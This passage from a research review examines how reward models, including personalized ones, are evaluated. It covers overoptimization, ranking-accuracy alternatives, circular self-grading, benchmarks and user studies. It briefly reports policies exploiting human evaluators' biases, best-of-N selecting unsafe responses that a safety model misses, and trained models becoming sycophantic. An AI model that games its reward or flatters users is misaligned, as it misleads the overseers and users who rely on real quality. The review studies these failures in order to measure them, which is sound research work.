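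Wen and colleagues saw both patterns in reward models of similar accuracy. Best-of-N caused almost no decline when the true reward came from the model trained on unaltered choices, but when it came from a model trained with 15% of the choices reversed, nearly every other reward model eventually made the results worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods. The formula that describes it in reinforcement learning also fits their results, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the true reward. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem.

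Human evaluators can also miss the decline. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which training on human preferences raised performance by 9.4 points as judged by human evaluators, but lowered it by 1.8 points on a more reliable measure. The policy had learned to exploit the evaluators' biases.

A safety filter doesn't solve the problem if it also makes mistakes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard responses a safety model rejects and then pick the one with the highest reward from the rest. Unsafe responses that the safety model misses may have high rewards, so drawing more samples can make the system more likely to choose one.

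One remedy is to update the reward model during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a small simulated task. The reward model was accurate on the starting policy's outputs, but it became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward began to fall. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples typical of the current policy restored its accuracy on such outputs. After three rounds of policy training, the policy was close to the best possible, while the policy from ordinary training had stopped improving.

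### Alternatives to ranking accuracy

Shang and colleagues adapted accuracy to reflect their classification of errors. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a reversed pair as a mistake if the rejected response scores below the policy's average reward. In the three-response example, the wide rewards average 0.4 and the reversed pair scores 0.2 and 0.0, so harm-aware accuracy is 100%, while ordinary accuracy is 67%. The measure can be too lenient, because it also doesn't count an error when a reward model gives the best response a very low score.

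The researchers tested harm-aware accuracy with four language models, each trained with 13 reward models. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used for training.

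Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, ask whether a reward model ranks whole policies correctly. Their policy preference alignment coefficient (PPAC) doesn't require reinforcement learning with the reward model being tested. It takes four steps:

1. Train a policy to imitate the rejected behavior in a set of comparisons.
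2. Use the chosen behavior to estimate how valuable each action is, then improve the policy in stages. This produces a series of policies that should run from worst to best.
3. Run each policy and add up the rewards that the reward model gives it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these totals and the known order of the policies. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means the reverse order.

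In a simulated running task, PPAC gave the true reward a score of 0.99. The score fell to 0.75 when the reward included a small bonus for an unrelated goal, to 0.52 with a large bonus, and to −0.93 for random rewards. An existing measure based on pairs gave the first three rewards the same perfect score.

However, the researchers tested PPAC only on this task and a small grid world, not on language models. The method assumes that all the chosen behavior comes from one expert who acts optimally. Pooling the choices of people with different preferences would violate that assumption. Developers could calculate a separate PPAC for each user, but a handful of comparisons would rarely be enough to estimate the value of each action. The guarantee that the policies improve at every stage depends on that estimate.

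## What tests of personalized reward models have found

Most papers on personalized reward models report only ranking accuracy. The few that also examine what the policy writes have mostly found that fitting the reward to each user adds little beyond a good global reward model, and that putting a few of the user's own examples in the prompt can work better. These tests also have weaknesses, and some of their results conflict.

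### Policy accuracy

Rezk and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested VPL, PAL, PReF and two versions of LoRe, along with a simple baseline called MPU that trains a small separate network for each user. They also included P-DPO, a version of DPO with a learned vector for each user. The non-personalized baselines included three global reward models. One of these, GenARM, learns to score each next token. The tests used three datasets:

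| Dataset | Training users | New users | Comparisons per training user | Comparisons per new user | Reward model size | Policy sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 10 | 31 | 2,097 | 100 | 135M | 135M to 1.7B |
| PRISM | 1,232 | 139 | 22.1 | 14.5 | 0.5B | 0.5B to 7B |
| Pref-LaMP | 485 | 126 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 0.5B | 0.5B to 7B |

Policy accuracy applies the scoring rule for reward-guided decoding to a response that already exists, by adding up the scores of its tokens:

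$$s(y\mid x,z)=\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\,r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},z)\Big].$$

A response's score is its total log-probability plus λ times the sum of its rewards, and a pair counts as correct if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. The weight λ can therefore change whether a pair counts as correct. Suppose the chosen response has a total log-probability of −12 and rewards that add up to 3, while the rejected one has −10 and 0. The rejected response scores higher when λ = 0.5 (−10 to −10.5), but the chosen one scores higher when λ = 1 (−9 to −10). On TLDR and PRISM, Rezk and colleagues set λ for each reward model to the value that gave the highest policy accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training users.

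The TLDR users have simple preferences between two styles, which apparently makes this version of the dataset easier than the one Bose and colleagues used. The results for new users were:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | 360M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 55.1% |
| Global | 73.7% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
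| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| None (policy alone) | – | 62.0% | 61.6% | 64.6% |

LoRe kept nearly all of its accuracy, while MPU's accuracy fell to little better than guessing. Every reward model in the table except LoRe made the policy rank less accurately than it did alone. PAL had the highest ranking accuracy, 87.0%, but its design doesn't support reward-guided decoding.

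Rezk and colleagues use Kendall's tau to summarize the relationship between ranking accuracy and policy accuracy. Tau is the share of pairs of methods that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.31 for the smallest policy and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger two. At 0.08, the two measures agree on only 54% of pairs.

However, only eight methods have both figures, and two unrelated rankings of eight items would give a tau of at least 0.31 in either direction more than a quarter of the time. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship or a moderately strong one. The contrast between LoRe and MPU is more convincing, because a 6-point gap in ranking accuracy became a 26- to 31-point gap in policy accuracy.

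The comparison with the policy alone isn't quite fair, because the policy alone is scored by average log-probability per token, while the guided score is a sum. Suppose a 10-token response averages −1 per token and a 20-token response averages −0.8. The longer response has the higher average, but the shorter one has the higher sum (−10 versus −16). A method's policy accuracy can therefore differ from that of the policy alone even if the method's reward has no influence.

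On PRISM, tau was also low, between 0.17 and 0.29. According to the paper's main text, VPL has the highest policy accuracy there, although its ranking accuracy is 9.5 points below the global model's. The appendix supports this only for the two smaller policies:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy, 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 77.9% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
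| VPL | 68.4% | 66.4% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 63.8% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.8% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.6% |

The test set has only 139 pairs, so each pair accounts for 0.7 points. VPL and the global model are effectively tied, with gaps of fewer than three pairs in either direction.

The global model's policy accuracy is the same whichever policy it guides. This suggests that its reward outweighs the policy's log-probability in the total score. If so, the drop from 77.9% to 64.5% comes mostly from the model's unreliable scores for unfinished text.

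### Comparing generated titles with the ones authors wrote

Policy accuracy is still measured on responses the policy did not write. Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of research papers to test what the policy itself writes. In each comparison, the chosen title is the author's own and the rejected one belongs to another paper with a similar abstract. The policy also writes a title for each new abstract, and the test measures how closely it matches the author's.

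The main measure is ROUGE-1, which combines the share of generated words that appear in the author's text with the share of the author's words that appear in the generated text. If the author wrote "Learning rewards from few comparisons" and the policy writes "Learning user rewards from comparisons", four of the five words in each phrase appear in the other, so the score is 80. "Personalization with little feedback" would score 0, although the author might have liked it just as well.

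In-context learning put eight of the author's past examples in the prompt. One version chose them at random, and the other retrieved examples relevant to the new abstract:

| Method | 0.5B policy | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Global reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Random examples in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
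| Retrieved examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

Putting examples in the prompt helped the two smaller policies little or not at all. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, retrieved examples beat the best reward model by almost three points, so Rezk and colleagues recommend them for any policy with at least 3 billion parameters.

LoRe's ranking accuracy on Pref-LaMP was 65.6% and the global reward model's was 85.0%, but the titles written with their guidance were of the same quality. Titles guided by an averaged version of MPU scored within 0.1 points of both at every policy size. Since such different reward models led to nearly the same result, they probably had very little effect on the text. The half-point gain over the unguided 7B policy may come from another feature of the decoding procedure.

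When a reward model clearly changed the text, it usually made the text worse. One global model, which averages the reward over all tokens, had a policy accuracy of 78.4% with the 7B policy, but its titles scored only 38.9 on ROUGE-1. Across the methods, neither ranking accuracy nor policy accuracy correlated positively with ROUGE-1 at any policy size.

Pref-LaMP is a better test of writing than of ranking. A global model with no information about the author picks the right title 85% of the time, probably because the rejected title often mentions something absent from the abstract. The topic may also help in-context learning, since researchers reuse their technical terms and examples from an author's related papers therefore supply words likely to appear in the new title. Repeating the test with examples from a different author in the same field would show how much of the gain from in-context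 learning is specific to the author.

The comparison also favored in-context learning, which put the examples directly in the 7B policy's prompt, while a reward model with only 0.5 billion parameters had to learn each author's preferences. The study therefore shows that small reward models add little through reward-guided decoding. It doesn't test larger reward models, best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning with a personalized reward.

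Retrieval did less well in other studies. *PrefReward* (2026) found that decoding guided by user-specific rewards produced more personalized text than retrieval did, with Llama2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2B-IT as policies. These older models may be worse at using examples, as Rezk and colleagues' smallest policies were.

Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context*, used LaMP-QA, a set of questions that each come with criteria for a good answer for the person who asked. Adding three of the user's past questions to the prompt raised the average score, on a 0-to-1 scale, from 0.336 to 0.359 with one policy and from 0.378 to 0.393 with another, but lowered it from 0.375 to 0.370 with a third. Past questions show a person's interests, but unlike past titles, they don't show what the finished text should look like.

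### Why a reward model can't grade the text it guided

Some earlier papers reported large improvements from reward-guided decoding. Rezk and colleagues attribute these claims to a circular test, in which the same reward model guides the generation and then scores the result against unguided text.

To take an extreme case, suppose a reward model gives one point for every exclamation mark. Guided responses will contain more exclamation marks, so the reward model will prefer nearly all of them, whether or not any reader does. Here are the results of the circular test on Pref-LaMP with the 7B policy, next to the change in ROUGE-1 compared with no personalization:

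| Reward model | Share of comparisons "won" by its own judgment | Change in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 99.9% | +0.5 |
| GenARM | 99.8% | −0.3 |
| LoRe, alternating version | 96.3% | −4.4 |
| Global, averaged over tokens | 84.4% | −6.6 |
| LoRe | 73.7% | +0.5 |
| VPL | 48.4% | −7.9 |

GenARM "won" at least 99.8% of the time with every policy, but it improved ROUGE-1 only with the smallest policy, by half a point. The losses for VPL and the alternating version of LoRe varied widely between training runs, so some runs probably failed outright.

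The problem is milder when the judge is a separate model but uses the same criteria as the training. Amirizaniani and colleagues trained a policy to search a user's history several times before answering, and the 7B version scored 0.526 on average. The same judging model, applying the same kind of criteria, provided both the training rewards and the test scores. The test questions were new, so the policy could not have memorized the answers, but it may still have learned what this particular judge rewards.

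### A benchmark built from personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, also draws on LaMP-QA. It contains 2,830 questions from different users, with about five personal criteria for each. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to every question, following instructions to meet the criteria in one and avoid them in the other.

Five annotators, each covering a different part of the data, then scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated answers that drew complaints. Chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 on the personal criteria, and rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. The chosen answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on helpfulness, although the researchers treated the two kinds of answer as equal in general quality. The two also differ slightly in style, since a simple classifier could identify the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time using only the frequency of common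 function words.

These differences help explain how a model can do well without knowing anything about the user. The highest accuracy in the main test was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle. None of the models received the user's history, so this figure shows how well general preferences predict personal ones. When the same model received the criteria, its accuracy was more than 20 points higher because it knew what the user wanted.

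Giving reward models a user's history didn't close that gap. When the researchers inserted the ten past items most relevant to the current question, the average accuracy of off-the-shelf reward models fell. These models have learned to judge an answer against its prompt, and adding a list of old questions changes that prompt. Accuracy recovered when a separate model turned the history into predicted criteria, and it often rose above its original level.

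Further training gave mixed results. Including the user's history helped personalized reward models with an 8-billion-parameter base in 12 of 15 cases. With a 3-billion-parameter base, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored one to three points lower. *Using Context Is Not Enough* reports similar problems when a user's past comparisons are put in a reward model's prompt, and proposes updating the model's parameters on those comparisons instead.

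Another experiment tested whether the benchmark's scores predict the quality of a policy's answers. Six general reward models guided Qwen2.5-0.5B, through best-of-16 sampling and through PPO. A larger model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on the users' criteria. Without a reward model, the policy averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Average accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
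| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Spearman's rank correlation between the benchmark and the results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For the older PersonalRewardBench, the correlation with best-of-16 results was only 0.09 for both the Chatbot Arena and PRISM parts, and the correlation with PPO results was 0.03 for Chatbot Arena and 0.14 for PRISM. But two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

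The correlations also depend heavily on one model, InternLM2 1.8B, which came last on the benchmark and second in both tests of the policy. Without it, they would be 0.70 and 0.90. The paper calls its rankings statistically robust because each accuracy is based on about a thousand pairs per subject, but the correlations are still calculated from only six models.

The comparison with the older test sets favors the new benchmark, because the judge scores answers to the benchmark's own questions using the same criteria that defined its pairs. The judge agreed with the annotators on 97.5% of those pairs, but these were easy cases, in which one answer met nearly all the criteria and the other almost none. The small policy's answers mostly fell near the bottom of the scale, where the judge had to make finer distinctions. The PPO runs also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model,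 so overoptimization may explain the scores below 0.136.

The two studies draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers. Rezk and colleagues conclude that no existing ranking measure predicts what a policy will write, while *Personalized RewardBench* calls its own accuracy a faithful predictor. The benchmark's correlations are 0.20 and 0.33 in Kendall's tau, which Rezk and colleagues would call weak. Both results fit the earlier finding that ranking accuracy leaves out much of what a policy needs from a reward. Neither study is large enough to show how strong the relationship between ranking accuracy and policy output is for personalized models.

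### Selecting from 64 candidates

Rezk and colleagues left out best-of-N because generating many responses takes too long. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* tested it in September 2026 with 64 candidates from Qwen2.5-7B for each prompt. The measure was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a response and a reference text share in the same order. For six of the nine datasets, the reference text was something the user had written. For the other three, which were question-answering datasets, it was a reference answer from *Personalized RewardBench*.

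A perfect selector would have kept improving the match as the number of candidates grew to 64. Four general reward models were given the user's profile in the prompt, but the best of them achieved at most 23% of the possible gain, and on question answering it did no better than taking the first sample.

Personalized methods had a clearer success than any reward model in the Pref-LaMP tests when the task was to explain why a product or business would suit a user, the one setting where the researchers could test them. The researchers built comparisons automatically by treating the candidate closer to the user's own text as the preferred one. On Amazon products, ROUGE-L was 0.263 for VPL, 0.260 for PAL and PReF, and 0.250 for LoRe, compared with 0.203 for a general-purpose judge without a persona. This suggests that a reward fitted to the policy's own outputs can help select among them.

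But the success had almost nothing to do with the individual user. Giving each trained method another user's vector or examples changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.0008. The methods had evidently learned what such explanations look like in general. One reason is that the policy had already seen the user's profile when it wrote the candidates, which left little personalization for the selector to add. A developer who reported only the gain over the general-purpose judge would have wrongly credited it to personalization.

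### Tests with real users

The most direct evidence comes from people who judge models fitted to their own past choices. For Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned about two years after supplying their original ratings. Each of them talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unmodified.
- The same model after DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM comparisons.
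- The same model after P-DPO, with a learned vector for each participant.
- An 8B or 70B Llama model whose prompt contained the participant's demographic details, in some cases with a written summary of their preferences.

| Model | Chosen as the best first response | Rating after the conversation, compared with unmodified (0–100 scale) | Average length of first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized training | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters |
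| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |

Training on human preferences clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from the pooled data. Personalization added a statistically significant 1.5 points to the ratings but made no significant difference to which model people ranked first after the full conversation. All the participants had also supplied training data, so the study doesn't show what would happen with new users. It tested P-DPO rather than a reward model, though both learn from the same kind of comparisons.

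Length explains part of the pattern. Each additional 100 characters in the first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. At that rate, the prompted model's shorter responses would make its odds 0.82 times those of the unmodified model, close to the 0.80 that Kirk and colleagues measured. The two trained models wrote responses of equal length, so length can't explain the gap between them. Both were also more sycophantic than the other models, and participants favored sycophantic responses.

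Participants' prompts described them in words, while the Pref-LaMP prompts showed complete examples of the author's writing. This difference may explain why prompting did poorly here but in-context learning succeeded on Pref-LaMP. In the tests of SynthesizeMe described earlier, examples also helped a 70B judge more than a written persona did.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the participants. When it ranked the same conversations as a participant, it identified that person's favorite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. The simulation got the broad order of the four models right but ranked pooled training above personalized training. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for rejecting a bad model, but they can't detect a personal benefit this small.

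Smaller studies have found mixed results on whether people prefer personalized responses. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred a personalized assistant's response in 62% of comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the response that used their personal memories in 43.3% of comparisons when the model was instructed to use them cautiously. When the prompt encouraged heavy use, they preferred that response in only 34.6% of comparisons and the response without memories in 49.3%.

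In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) gave five models facts about a user that annotators had judged relevant to the request. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than a generic one. All the language models used as judges gave higher ratings than the annotators did. Several also gave higher ratings to responses that openly mentioned the user's traits, but such mentions made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. Scores from reward models trained on the annotators' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. However, the annotators were judging on behalf of other people and might have missed what a particular user would value.

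Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) give the most optimistic estimate, in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They used about 115,000 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how tastes for accuracy, length and formatting vary. They then simulated a system that picks the best of ten models' responses for each user. Its picks beat the single best model's responses 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a system that considered only the prompt.

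Stating the user's tastes in the prompt worked about as well. On a subset of 100 prompts, it won 68% of the time, and combining it with selection won 77%. No user judged these responses. The estimated preference model both chose the responses and calculated how often users would prefer them, so the results share some of the circularity that Rezk and colleagues describe. The win rates also depend on the system knowing each user's tastes exactly. In a simulation where it had to learn them from 40 comparisons, it gained 58% of the added benefit of knowing the user.

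### An order for testing

Tests of ranking are cheap but can miss serious failures, while tests with users are expensive and need large samples. It makes sense to run them in the following order and to fix any problem before moving on:

1. **Run the simple alternatives.** Generate responses with no personalization, with a well-tuned global reward model, and with several of the user's past examples in the prompt. If the examples work well enough, the developer may not need a personalized reward model.
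2. **Measure ranking accuracy on new users.** Compare the personalized model with the global one on the same pairs, then repeat the test with another user's history to see how much of any lead is personal.
3. **Test the rule that will guide generation.** For reward-guided decoding, this means policy accuracy, with λ chosen on separate users. For best-of-N, it means checking whether the highest-scoring of the policy's own responses is actually good. A poor result reveals a fault, but a good one doesn't guarantee good writing.
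4. **Judge the generated text independently.** Compare it with text the users wrote, or use a judge that had no part in guiding or training the policy. Swap the user vectors again, and check for changes in length, correctness, safety and flattery.
5. **Ask the users.** Have people who weren't in the training data compare the responses blind. The comparison should include the global model, because an advantage over an untrained model may come entirely from pooled preferences. If users preferred the personalized responses by the same ratio as in *PRISM-X*, they would choose them over the pooled model's about 53% of the time. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability takes about 2,600 independent choices.
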